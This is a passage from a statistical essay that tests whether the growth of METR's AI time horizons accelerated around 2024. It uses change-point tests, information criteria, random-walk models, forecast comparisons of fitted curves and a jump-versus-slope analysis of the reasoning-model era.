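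Statisticians call this the Davies problem, after Robert Davies, who wrote about it in 1977 and 1987. In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, Andrews (1993) gave the same reason why tests for a break at an unknown date have unusual distributions.

### Tests that allow for the search

Andrews's supremum test computes the statistic at every candidate date, takes the maximum, and compares it with the distribution of such maxima when nothing changed. The search leaves out dates near the ends of the series, where too few observations remain on one side. Andrews (2003), a correction to his earlier tables, gives the 5% thresholds for a change in one coefficient. The threshold is 3.79 if the date is fixed at the middle of the sample, 8.68 for a search over the middle 70%, and 9.71 for a search over the middle 90%. If the test allows both the level and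 the slope to change, as with separate lines, the threshold for the middle 70% is 11.72.

Taking the maximum is only one way to combine the test statistics from the candidate dates. Andrews and Ploberger (1994), in *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative*, derived tests that average over the dates and have the best possible power in large samples. According to the manual for the Stata command *estat sbsingle*, a plain average suits small changes, an exponentially weighted average suits larger ones, and the maximum has much less power than either. In the manual's example, which tests for a break in the US federal funds rate, the maximum gives a p-value of 0.044 and the average gives 0.147. An analyst who tries both and reports the lower p-value has searched over tests as well as dates.

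Davies instead adjusted the threshold by bounding the chance that the statistic exceeds it at any date. The bound is the ordinary p-value plus a term that grows with how much the statistic can vary as the date moves. *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative* (Davies, 2002) extends the method to linear models in which the size of the noise is unknown, as it is here. Estima, a maker of econometrics software, points out that the adjustment allows for only one parameter that loses its meaning when there is no change. The joined model has only one such parameter, the break date.

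For the fourteen release dates, a bound of this kind puts the 5% threshold at about 10.1. This is higher than Andrews's 8.68, mainly because his figure assumes a very long series. The observed value, 21.9, is well above both. Its p-value is about 0.0007 if one ignores the search and at most about 0.005 after allowing for it. If the models scatter independently around the trend, the search alone cannot explain the bend.

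Simulation is the most flexible remedy. The analyst fits a single line with no break, then uses it to generate thousands of artificial series with the same release dates and realistic noise. The analyst then runs the same full search on each artificial series as on the real one. The p-value is the share of artificial series with a maximum $F$ of 21.9 or more. This method needs no large-sample theory, and the artificial noise can account for shared task error or sibling models.

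O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's thresholds perform poorly when the explanatory variables are very persistent or the size of the noise changes over time. They proposed a "wild bootstrap", a simulation that keeps each observation's residual in its place and multiplies it by a random number, so noisy periods stay noisy. The time-horizon series may need this treatment because its scatter is 0.66 doublings before 2024 and 0.21 afterwards.

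### BIC

Many analysts avoid significance tests and compare the models with a score. For a least-squares fit with normally distributed errors, the Bayesian information criterion is

$$\mathrm{BIC} = n\ln\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{n}\right) + k\ln n,$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $k$ the number of fitted parameters. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second charges $\ln n$ for every parameter. The lower score wins.

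A single line has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Joined lines have four, since the break date counts as well as the extra slope. Two separate lines have five: two levels, two slopes and a date. Each model also estimates the size of the noise, but this adds the same amount to every score and cancels. With fourteen models, $\ln n$ is 2.64. For the single line and the joined lines, the scores are

$$14\ln\frac{5.113}{14} + 2\ln 14 = -14.10+5.28 = -8.82,$$

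$$14\ln\frac{1.711}{14} + 4\ln 14 = -29.43+10.56 = -18.87.$$

| Model | Parameters | RSS | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 5.11 | −8.8 |
| Joined lines | 4 | 1.71 | −18.9 |
| Two separate lines | 5 | 1.61 | −17.1 |

The joined lines score 10 points better than the single line and about 2 points better than the separate lines. Half the difference between two models' scores approximates the natural logarithm of how many times more strongly the data support the better-scoring model, so a 10-point difference would correspond to odds of about 150 to 1 for a break.

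Those odds are too generous, partly because BIC treats the break date as an ordinary parameter. With fourteen observations, the joined lines get the lower BIC whenever $F$ exceeds 5.04, barely above the 4.84 threshold for a test with a date fixed in advance. By the Davies-type bound, up to about a fifth of series with a constant slope and independent scatter would pass 5.04. A lower BIC alone is therefore weak evidence of a break in a series this short, although the real series passes by a wide margin.

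BIC also contains a hidden assumption about what was likely before anyone saw the data. A critic of one of the forum analyses described below objected that the choice between one line and two depends on prior beliefs, and that BIC is not a principled way to include them. The critic proposed stating the prior odds explicitly, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a single line, and multiplying them by the ratio of the two models' marginal likelihoods. A model's marginal likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed data, averaged over all the parameter values thought possible beforehand. A model with a free break date spreads its prior probability over many dates, most of which fit worse than the best one. These poor dates lower the model's marginal likelihood, whereas BIC takes the fit at the best date and subtracts a standard penalty.

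We can apply the proposal to the fourteen horizons by assuming that a break was equally likely at any time between GPT-3 and GPT-5. We also give the change in slope a normal prior centred on zero, with a typical size of one to two doublings a year for a break in mid-2024. The ratio of marginal likelihoods is then about 16, not 150. With this ratio, prior odds of 4 to 1 for the single line become odds of 4 to 1 for a break, or a probability of 80%. Even prior odds would give a probability of 94%.

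The prior still affects the ratio even when it is stated openly. If the analyst had allowed for far larger changes in slope, the ratio would be smaller, because more of the prior probability would have been on changes that did not happen. Like BIC, this calculation also assumes that each AI model's distance from the line is independent of its neighbours'.

### A trend that wanders

All the tests above treat the trend as a fixed line from which models stray and to which they return. The trend itself may wander instead. In a random walk with drift, each new level starts from the last one:

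$$y_{i+1} = y_i + \mu\,\Delta_i + w\sqrt{\Delta_i}\;z_i.$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the time in years between two models, $\mu$ is the constant underlying rate, $z_i$ is a standard normal random number, and $w$ is the typical size of the wander over one year. A good year raises the level permanently, and growth continues from there at the same expected rate. AI progress could plausibly behave like this, since laboratories build on earlier advances.

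A run of good years in such a series looks just like a steeper slope. The earlier example had six evenly spaced models in the 18 months on either side of a date chosen in advance. If a random walk replaces the independent scatter, the difference between the two fitted slopes has a standard deviation of $1.19w$, even though $\mu$ never changes. But the models in each window stay close to their own fitted line, because a random walk moves only a little between neighbouring points. Their scatter around that line is about $0.4w$, so the usual formula gives a standard error of only $0.45w$ for the difference.

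The real error is 2.6 times the calculated one, so a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would report a change when there is none about two times in five, even before any search for the date. This holds for any $w$, because $w$ cancels from the ratio. If $w$ is one doubling, the slopes in the two windows typically differ by 1.19 doublings a year by chance, nearly as much as the 1.29 difference from a real change in doubling time from seven months to four.

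The fourteen horizons look far less decisive under this model. From GPT-2 to GPT-4o, the horizon rose by 1.50 doublings a year, and from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 by 3.24. The difference is 1.74. With a break at GPT-4o, the date that gives the largest $F$, the remaining variation gives $w$ = 0.96. The standard error of the difference is

$$0.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{5.24}+\frac{1}{1.53}} = 0.88,$$

where 5.24 and 1.53 are the lengths of the two periods in years. The change is only 2.0 standard errors, which corresponds to an $F$ of 3.9. Andrews's threshold of 8.68 corresponds to 2.95 standard errors.

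This calculation somewhat understates the evidence for a break, because it counts measurement error as wander. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contributes most to the estimated wander, because its horizon was almost one doubling longer than GPT-4o's after only 38 days. If each horizon has an independent measurement error of 0.25 doublings, as METR's re-runs suggested, then $w$ falls to between 0.56 and 0.77. The change then rises to 2.3 standard errors if $w$ is estimated without a break, or 3.0 if it is estimated with one. So the same fourteen numbers give strong evidence of a break if the scatter is independent, but borderline evidence at best if the trend wanders.

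Economists have long tried to distinguish a trend that wanders randomly from one that breaks. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) lists tests for this among three major innovations of the preceding fifteen years, along with tests for a break of unknown timing and methods for estimating when a break occurred. Tests that distinguish the two kinds of trend need a long series to work well, and including only record-setting models makes the distinction harder still. A model that sets a record by luck stays on the frontier until a better one arrives, so the frontier cannot show the return to trend that would be evidence against random wandering.

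Conclusions about a change in trend can be unstable, as productivity statistics show. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* examined whether labour productivity growth in Canada slowed after 1990. It found mixed evidence, and the conclusion varied considerably from year to year as statisticians revised old figures and added new ones. METR's series has far fewer observations and has already had a change of task suite and a correction to its curve fits.

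### Two forum analyses of METR's series

Two analysts have fitted breaks to METR's data on frontier models and posted the results on an online forum. One tested whether a piecewise fit beats a straight line, reasoning that if it didn't, the change in trend would be a fluke that needed no explanation. The piecewise fit had the better BIC. The analyst then removed 20% of the models at random, refitted both the line and the piecewise trend, and repeated this several thousand times to see how often the piecewise fit still had the better BIC.

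A reader with long experience of piecewise regression replied that the position of the bend is usually fragile, above all when the two slopes are similar, and predicted that it would move by several months. The analyst went back and collected the break dates from the reduced data sets:

| Percentile | Break date | Calendar date |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2023.00 | start of January 2023 |
| 25th | 2024.14 | late February 2024 |
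| 50th | 2024.31 | late April 2024 |
| 75th | 2024.35 | early May 2024 |
| 95th | 2024.36 | mid-May 2024 |

Half the fits put the break within a span of about eleven weeks in spring 2024, but the distribution has a long early tail, with one fit in twenty putting it at or before the start of 2023. On the late side, the dates cluster near mid-May 2024. GPT-4o came out on 13 May, which is also the best break date in the fourteen-model fit. The estimated date therefore depends partly on how low METR's measurement of GPT-4o happens to be.

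The other analysis compared a straight line, a quadratic curve and a piecewise fit, with software choosing the break date. The software placed the break in March 2024 for 50% horizons and April 2024 for 80% horizons. To guard against overfitting, the analysis used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is like BIC but has a penalty of 2 per parameter instead of $\ln n$. The piecewise fit had the best AIC for both the 50% and 80% horizons.

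AIC also penalizes extra parameters too little in a short series. On the fourteen TH1 horizons, the joined lines beat the single line by 11.3 AIC points, and the usual small-sample correction reduces this to 6.2. The 50% and 80% horizons do not give independent dates for the break, because METR reads both off the same fitted curve for each model.

The two analyses roughly agree, but Epoch AI dates the acceleration in METR's series to October 2024. All these dates fall within the range of September 2023 to February 2025 found above, so they don't contradict each other. They do show that we can't tell from the series which event, if any, started the faster trend.

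### What resampling can show

Removing models at random shows whether a result depends on one or two of them. If the preference for a break had vanished whenever a particular model was missing, we would have had good reason to doubt it. On the fourteen TH1 horizons, leaving out GPT-4o still gives an $F$ of about 17, so the bend doesn't depend on that model, but the best break date moves from May to September 2024.

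However, resampling cannot estimate the probability that a steady trend would have produced the same bend. Every subset is drawn from the series that suggested the break and keeps about four-fifths of its models, so if noise happened to bend the full series, most subsets will have the same bend. The share of subsets that favour a break is therefore not a significance level, even when it is very high. Calculating a significance level would require artificial series without a break.

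The subsets also contain any errors in the horizons. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents, resamples METR's models 10,000 times to put bands around its projections. It explains that the bands reflect variation across the selected models, not the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks. METR's own intervals, by contrast, leave out variation across models.

Errors of this kind matter most near the bend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a curve that lets task difficulty rise unevenly with task length. The new fits substantially changed the horizons of six models in the range of 2 to 15 minutes, which includes the GPT-4 versions and GPT-4o. Some of the new values lie outside METR's 95% intervals. Resampling METR's published horizons could not have revealed a problem there.

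### The missing formal test

In an appendix to METR's paper, Kwa and colleagues wrote that if growth continued to exceed the earlier slope, "future work should apply change point analysis" to find out whether the difference is statistically significant. Growth did continue to exceed it, and the models METR has added since then, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, provide the kind of data this test needs.

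The paper contains one significance test, which found that o3 lies above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). It tests only one model's level, so an unusually good model or a one-off jump could produce the same result without any change of slope. Kwa and colleagues also compared the trend since 2023 on METR's longer tasks with the long-run trend, and described the difference as within the margin of error.

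No formal test for a break at an unknown date seems to have followed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes closest. One of its eight candidate curves is a piecewise fit that uses BIC to choose between a straight line and a line with one break. Epoch AI ranks the candidates by how well they predict later models, and calls its ranking method approximate and not a formal statistical test. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reanalyses METR's task data with a Bayesian model, but the four trends it compares are all smooth. Nguyen and Fithian leave release dates out of their model and do not test the trend.

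A convincing test would have to start from METR's individual task results. The analyst would simulate many sets of results under a constant rate of progress, with errors shared between models and a trend that can drift randomly, then compute each model's horizon and search for a break as in the real series. The result would depend most on the size of the drift, which the analyst would have to set before seeing the result because fourteen models are too few to estimate it well.

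## Gradual acceleration and the comparison of curves by forecast error

A broken line places the entire change in growth rate at one date. If the acceleration is gradual, the doubling time shortens continuously and the log2 series keeps getting steeper.

### Curves that keep getting steeper

Three simple curves for the log2 horizon $y$ behave this way:

$$\text{quadratic: } y = a+bt+ct^2, \qquad \text{exponential: } y = a+b\,e^{ct}, \qquad \text{hyperbolic: } y = a+\frac{b}{t_0-t}.$$

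At any moment, the doubling time is one divided by the slope. Each year, the quadratic's slope rises by the same amount and the exponential's slope by the same percentage. The hyperbola's slope rises by an ever larger percentage and becomes infinite at date $t_0$.

Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to complete every task a human expert can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If anyone builds such a system, the trend must reach infinity by its release date. But a hyperbola can fit a series well for decades and then fail. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population that became infinite in 2026. According to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO$_2$ Emissions* (2025), researchers found that data up to 2000 were compatible with nearly hyperbolic curves that became infinite in 2030, 2040 or 2050. Population growth slowed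 instead of following these curves.

One can rarely tell a smooth curve from a broken line in a short series. Suppose twelve models come out at three-month intervals, and the doubling time falls from seven months to four halfway through. The best-fitting quadratic stays within 0.11 doublings of the true broken line at all twelve release dates. With a scatter of 0.4 doublings, this misfit adds only about 3.5% to the residual sum of squares (RSS). Telling the two shapes apart with 80% power would take about 300 models in the same 33 months.

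The forecasts separate much sooner. One year after the last model, the quadratic is 0.9 doublings above the broken line. After two years it is 2.6 doublings above, or six times as high. By then the quadratic's doubling time has fallen to 2.4 months, while the broken line's is still four months.

The table compares five fits to the TH1 horizons of the fourteen record-setters. The forecasts are for two years after the release of Claude Opus 4.5.

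| Curve | Parameters | RSS | BIC | Doubling time, Nov 2025 | Forecast horizon, Nov 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 5.11 | −8.8 | 199 days | 29 hours |
| Joined lines | 4 | 1.71 | −18.9 | 124 days | 270 hours |
| Quadratic | 3 | 2.23 | −17.8 | 136 days | 230 hours |
| Exponential | 3 | 2.08 | −18.7 | 125 days | 460 hours |
| Hyperbola | 3 | 2.02 | −19.2 | 121 days | 730 hours |

The three smooth curves and the joined lines all fit far better than the single line, and their BIC scores are within 1.5 points of each other. On these data, the quadratic and the joined lines give similar forecasts because the models from 2019 to 2022 limit how much the quadratic can bend. The hyperbola's forecast is about three times as high. The hyperbola becomes infinite around 2036, but by the rough criterion used earlier for the break date, the data are compatible with any year from about 2032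 to 2052.

Moss reached a similar conclusion from METR's results on individual tasks. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating trends fit about equally well. The linear trend reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and the quadratic in November 2027. Moss also tried a curve with a singularity, but the estimated date of the singularity hardly moved from the prior assumption, so the data contained almost no information about that date.

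That analysis used only TH1.1 data, which start with GPT-4. A METR researcher objected that most of the alternatives would probably fit the data from 2019 onward badly, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. When Moss added the older models, the four trends still scored about equally, but the series had a visible kink that no smooth curve followed well. In a comment on the analysis, Korenblit fitted a broken line and found a bend in early 2024. When the broken and straight lines were combined, with weights chosen to best predict left-out data, the broken line got 64% of the weight, which Korenblit considered only a slight preference for it.

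### METR's case for a straight line

Kwa and colleagues chose the straight line deliberately. They had only twelve frontier models, and the line already had an R² of at least 0.96 with two parameters. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{\sum (y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

They judged that a curve with more parameters would be more likely to overfit than to predict accurately. A curve overfits when it bends to follow the noise in particular points. An extra parameter never worsens the best fit to existing data, but it can worsen forecasts, because the noise in later models' results will be different.

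They considered a double exponential, which is the exponential curve above with $y$ as the log horizon. It includes steady doubling as a limiting case, so it can always fit at least as well as steady doubling. They also considered an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off. Its early part looks almost exactly like steady exponential growth, so they thought it essentially impossible to predict a plateau before any sign of it appears.

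Their caution about extra parameters was reasonable, but a high R² is weak evidence about whether the rate changed. The fourteen horizons grow from seconds to hours, almost 13 doublings, and most of their variation comes from this overall growth. Replacing a single line with the joined lines raises R² only from 0.972 to 0.991, but the same improvement gave an $F$ of 21.9 in the test for a break. Even if every model lay exactly on the joined lines, with the slope rising by 83% in May 2024, a single line would still have an R² of 0.98.

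A close fit to past data can also favour the wrong curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The curve's growth slows towards a ceiling after its inflection point on 6 June 2025.

These errors are in squared minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, overestimating GPT-5's horizon by a factor of two adds about twelve million times as much squared error as doing the same for GPT-2. The last few models therefore determine almost the whole curve. An S-shaped curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. Record-setters from around June 2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes, so an inflection point at that date implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5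 came out five days after the last model in the data set, and its TH1 horizon was 289 minutes. Ge and colleagues did say that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are.

### Testing curves on later models

Expanding-window testing judges a curve by its predictions for models that played no part in the fit. It works as follows:

1. Fit each curve to the models released up to an early cutoff date.
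2. Use the fitted curves to predict the models released soon afterwards, for example in the next six months, and record the errors.
3. Move the cutoff forward to include the next model, then refit and predict again.
4. Continue to the end of the series and average each curve's errors.

A curve that fits noise in the early models' results will usually predict the later results badly. Predicting later results from earlier ones is a harder test than predicting a point left out of the middle of a series, which only requires interpolating between known neighbours.

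The table shows the results of applying the method to the fourteen TH1 horizons at three cutoffs, spaced so that the six-month test periods do not overlap. Errors are root-mean-square, in doublings. The "latest level" forecast starts from the newest record and continues at the average rate since GPT-2, which suits a trend that wanders around a constant underlying rate. The "reasoning only" line uses only reasoning models, which are trained to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024.

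| Last model in the fit | Models predicted | One line | Quadratic | Latest level | Reasoning only | Models since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.86 | – | – |
| o1 (Dec 2024) | 2 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 1 | 1.26 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The single line predicts too short a horizon for all six models, by a growing margin, and the quadratic has a smaller error each time. So the quadratic's extra parameter improved the forecasts, contrary to what METR had feared. But at the last two cutoffs, the "latest level" forecast matches or slightly beats the quadratic without assuming any acceleration. Part of the single line's error therefore comes from starting too low. At the first cutoff, the "latest level" forecast does worst because it starts from GPT-4o's unusually low horizon.

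The lines through recent models forecast far better still, but this is partly luck, because in December 2024 the reasoning line passed through only two models, released about three months apart. With a scatter of 0.2 doublings, a slope estimated from such a pair has a standard error of more than one doubling a year. A line through all the record-setters since 2024 predicts just as well as the reasoning line, so METR's series gives little reason to think that the type of model matters more than its release date.

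### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the fullest comparison of this kind, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* It uses four measures of capability:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), extended back to March 2022 with an earlier result for GPT-3.5.
- The natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on TH1.1.
- A mathematics index built from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MathArena, which range from competition problems to research-level mathematics.
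- An index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI built the mathematics index by applying the ECI formula to single questions instead of whole benchmarks, then rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The WeirdML index uses the same formula, with an adjustment for lucky guesses and for questions on which the best possible score is below 100%.

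Epoch AI prepared each data set in four ways. One version keeps only models that set a record on release. Another keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two turn the record-setters into a daily series. One holds the best score constant until the next record, and the other draws a straight line between records, which prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

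Epoch AI fitted eight candidates to each version, listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest:

| Candidate | Form |
|---|---|
| Global linear | $y=a+bt$ |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | One line or two joined lines, chosen by BIC |
| Log-augmented linear | $y=a+t(b+c\ln t)$ |
| Quadratic | $y=a+bt+ct^2$ |
| Power law | $y=a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ |
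| Exponential | $y=a+b\,e^{ct}$ |
| Hyperbolic | $y=a+b/(t_0-t)$ |

Epoch AI constrained the smooth curves so that they could accelerate but not slow down. The comparison can therefore show whether an accelerating curve predicts better than a steady trend, but not whether a gradually slowing one would.

The first cutoffs were January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. At each cutoff, Epoch AI measured the error on the next data point and on all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month error as its main criterion in advance, so it could not pick the period that gave the most striking result. For the two versions based on individual releases, it averaged the errors both by model and by day. This gives six rankings for each measure and 24 in all.

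Epoch AI then checked how stable each ranking was by removing one model at a time, or one continuous 10% block of a daily series, and recalculating the errors. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined a set of best-performing curves. With 20 or fewer models, each removal is at least 5% of the trials, so removing one influential model is enough to add a curve to the set.

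### What Epoch AI found

Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, relative to a single line fitted to data from 2023 onward. The reasoning split performed best across these three measures. Reasoning models started above the non-reasoning trend, and their scores then rose about two to three times as fast. Having both a jump and a steeper slope matters for how much of the recent pace can last. The main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

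For each measure, several accelerating curves predicted about equally well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. These near-ties also leave the shape of the acceleration uncertain. A sharp break in 2024 and a gradual curve both predict later models' results better than a steady line, but they imply different current doubling times and very different horizons in a few years.

The comparison provides less independent evidence than 24 separate rankings would, because largely the same models appear in all of them. Successive test windows also overlap. With a six-month window, METR's measurement of o3 falls in the test period after three cutoffs, those set at the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If that measurement were high by chance, it would count against the steady line three times. Only four complete, non-overlapping six-month periods fit between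 January 2024 and the report's publication.

Hindsight gives the reasoning split a further advantage. The piecewise candidate has to estimate a break from the data available at each cutoff, and uses a single line until BIC favours two. In the reasoning split, the division between models is already specified. Nobody choosing candidates in January 2024 would have included it, because no reasoning model was publicly available. At any cutoff before September 2024, there are also no reasoning models to fit, and estimating a slope requires at least two. The split's success shows that it describes the recent data well, but nobody made that forecast before the change.

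Epoch AI acknowledges that the division is not clean. Over the same few months, laboratories increased the computing power models use while answering and relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A forecast comparison cannot separate these changes. Part of the bend in the time-horizon series may also come from METR's scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, the range record-setting models crossed in 2024.

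The comparison is not a formal test, so it does not show how often at least one of the seven more flexible curves would have a lower forecast error than a steady trend when the true trend is steady and the noise is realistic. Simulating series with a constant rate could measure this, as it can in a test for a break.

WeirdML V2 was the only measure that a single line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's restrictions may explain this. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest. If this explanation is right, the speed-up may be real but limited to such tasks.

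The WeirdML result is also weak evidence of steady progress. The data cover only about a year before the first reasoning models, so the earlier slope is uncertain. The first cutoff was January 2025, after o1-preview and o1 had come out, so none of the forecasts tests whether a steady line fitted only to earlier models would have missed a change when reasoning models arrived.

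## A one-off jump from reasoning models or a lasting change of rate

In Epoch AI's comparison, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts, and the reasoning line started higher and rose faster. If reasoning only raised the level of time horizons, later models should return to the old pace of one doubling every seven months, but if it increased the growth rate, the faster pace should last as long as its causes do.

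### A model with a jump and a change of slope

Adding a step to the piecewise model allows for both:

$$y_i = a + b\,t_i + d\cdot\mathbf{1}[t_i\ge\tau] + c\,\max(0,\;t_i-\tau) + \varepsilon_i.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[t_i\ge\tau]$ is 1 for models released on or after the date $\tau$ and 0 for earlier ones. The jump $d$ is measured in doublings, so $d=1$ means the horizon doubles at $\tau$. As before, $c$ is the change in slope. Setting $d=0$ gives the joined lines of the earlier fits, and setting $c=0$ gives a jump with no change in slope.

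The table shows how far horizons would be above the old seven-month trend in four cases. The sizes are chosen so that all four cases give the same value after one year.

| What changes at $\tau$ | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 1.29 doublings | 2.4 times | 2.4 times | 2.4 times |
| Doubling time falls from seven months to four | 2.4 times | 5.9 times | 14 times |
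| Half of each | 2.4 times | 3.8 times | 5.9 times |
| Four-month doubling for 18 months, then seven again | 2.4 times | 3.8 times | 3.8 times |

The last row describes a temporary speed-up. The series ends up where a larger jump would have left it, but its first 18 months are identical to those of a lasting change of rate, so no test on data from those months can tell a temporary speed-up from a lasting one.

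The distinction between a one-off jump and a faster rate matters most for long extrapolations, which depend far more on the slope than on the level, as the o1 example from Kwa and colleagues showed. A target eight doublings away takes 56 months to reach at the old doubling time of seven months. A twofold jump cuts this to 49 months, and a four-month doubling time cuts it to 32. A jump would have to multiply the horizon by almost 11 to save as much time as the faster rate. More distant targets would require an even larger jump, because the faster rate saves another three months on every additional doubling, while the time saved by a jump of a given size is fixed.

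### How a jump steepens a fitted line

A straight line fitted across a one-off upward jump overstates the underlying slope. Suppose that model releases are spread evenly over $T$ years, that the true slope is $b$ throughout, and that the level jumps by $d$ doublings at the midpoint. The least-squares slope then exceeds $b$ by the covariance of the step with the release date, divided by the variance of the release date.

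For dates spread evenly over $T$, the variance is $T^2/12$. Half of the models come after the jump, and their average date is $T/4$ later than the middle of the window, so the covariance is $d\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac T4 = dT/8$. The extra slope is therefore

$$\Delta b = \frac{dT/8}{T^2/12} = \frac{1.5\,d}{T}.$$

In an 18-month window, a single twofold jump raises the fitted slope from 1.71 to 2.71 doublings a year, so an unchanged seven-month doubling time appears as 4.4 months. In a three-year window, the same jump adds half a doubling a year, and the doubling time appears as 5.4 months.

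The formula assumes many models. With an even number $n$ of them, the extra slope is multiplied by $n/(n+1)$, so six models in 18 months would give a fitted doubling time of 4.7 months instead of 4.4. The extra slope is also smaller when the jump is off-centre. If the jump comes after a fraction $f$ of the window, the extra slope is $6f(1-f)\,d/T$, so a jump a quarter of the way through adds three-quarters of the maximum.

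A one-off jump in the middle of an 18-month window would have to multiply horizons by 2.4 to make a steady seven-month doubling time look like four months. In a three-year window, it would have to multiply them by 6. The doubling times of 109 and 89 days for models since 2024 come from a window of less than two years, so a modest jump could explain much of the apparent speed-up.

### The cost of allowing for a jump

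An analyst can remove this bias by including $d$ in the fit, but the slope then becomes much less certain. A step in the middle of the window and the release date rise together, with a correlation of

$$\rho = \frac{T/8}{(T/\sqrt{12})\times\tfrac12} = \frac{\sqrt3}{2} = 0.87.$$

Adding a variable with this correlation multiplies the variance of the slope by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which is 4. The variance rises because, when the size of the jump is unknown, the slope can be estimated only from the trend inside each half of the window, and not from the difference in level between the halves. Each half has half the models and half the span, so it has one-eighth of the original $S$, and the two together have a quarter.

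With twelve models in 18 months and a scatter of 0.6 doublings, allowing for a jump raises the standard error of the slope from 0.37 to 0.74 doublings a year. A slope of 3 doublings a year would be 3.5 standard errors above the old 1.71 in the simple fit, but 1.7 in the fit with a jump. Getting back to the original precision would take about four times as many models in the same window. A longer window would also work. At a constant release rate, $S$ grows as the cube of the window's length, so the window would have to be $\sqrt[3]{4}$ = 1.6 times as long, or about 29 months.

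If the date of the jump is known, an analyst can compare the slope of only the models released after it with the old slope. With six record-setting models a year and a scatter of 0.4 doublings, about one year of later models gives an 80% chance of detecting a change in doubling time from seven months to four. With a scatter of 0.6 doublings, reaching the same chance takes about 16 months.

### Jump and slope in the record-setting models

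The fourteen TH1 horizons can be fitted with a jump alone, a change of slope alone, or both, with the date chosen by search each time.

| Model | RSS | BIC | Doubling time after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 5.11 | −8.8 | 199 days |
| Jump only | 2.5 | −13.5 | 212 days |
| Change of slope only | 1.71 | −18.9 | 124 days |
| Jump and change of slope | 1.61 | −17.1 | 120 days |

A change of slope fits better than any single jump, by about 5 BIC points. Adding a jump to the change of slope, which gives the separate lines fitted earlier, hardly improves on the change of slope alone. The best-fitting upward jump without a change of slope also fits poorly with the reasoning explanation, because it falls between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 in early 2025, about half a year after the first reasoning model. It multiplies horizons by 2.3. A jump at o1-preview leaves an RSS of 3.9.

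A more direct check is to fit the nine record-setters from GPT-4o onward with a constant slope and one jump of any size. Wherever the jump falls, the remaining slope is between 2.9 and 3.2 doublings a year, or one doubling every 114 to 126 days. At a scatter of 0.4, even the lowest of these slopes is 2.3 standard errors above the old rate. So one jump since GPT-4o does not explain the recent pace, though a boost spread over the whole period could.

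One forum reader saw such a boost in METR's 80% horizons. In this reading, the horizons stagnated after GPT-4, improved rapidly as laboratories scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to the old slope after o3. The 50% horizons weakly support this. On TH1, they doubled every 101 days from GPT-4o to o3 and every 137 days from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5. On the TH1.1 values that METR (2026) published, the doubling time rose more sharply, from 74 days to 158.

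The later stretch has only three models and lasts 222 days. If the first and last each have an independent measurement error of 0.25 doublings, the slope between them has a standard error of 0.58 doublings a year. The TH1.1 slope of 2.3 doublings a year is then compatible with both a full return to the old rate of 1.71 and a lasting four-month doubling time, which is a rate of 3, since each is about one standard error away.

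### Arguments for a temporary boost

The main candidate for a temporary cause of faster growth is agent training, which Kwa and colleagues identified when they introduced the time-horizon measure. Since 2024, laboratories have trained models to act as agents by rewarding them when a long sequence of actions achieves its goal. The resulting improvement may be a one-time gain from "picking low-hanging fruit", in which case horizon growth will slow once the easy improvements are used up.

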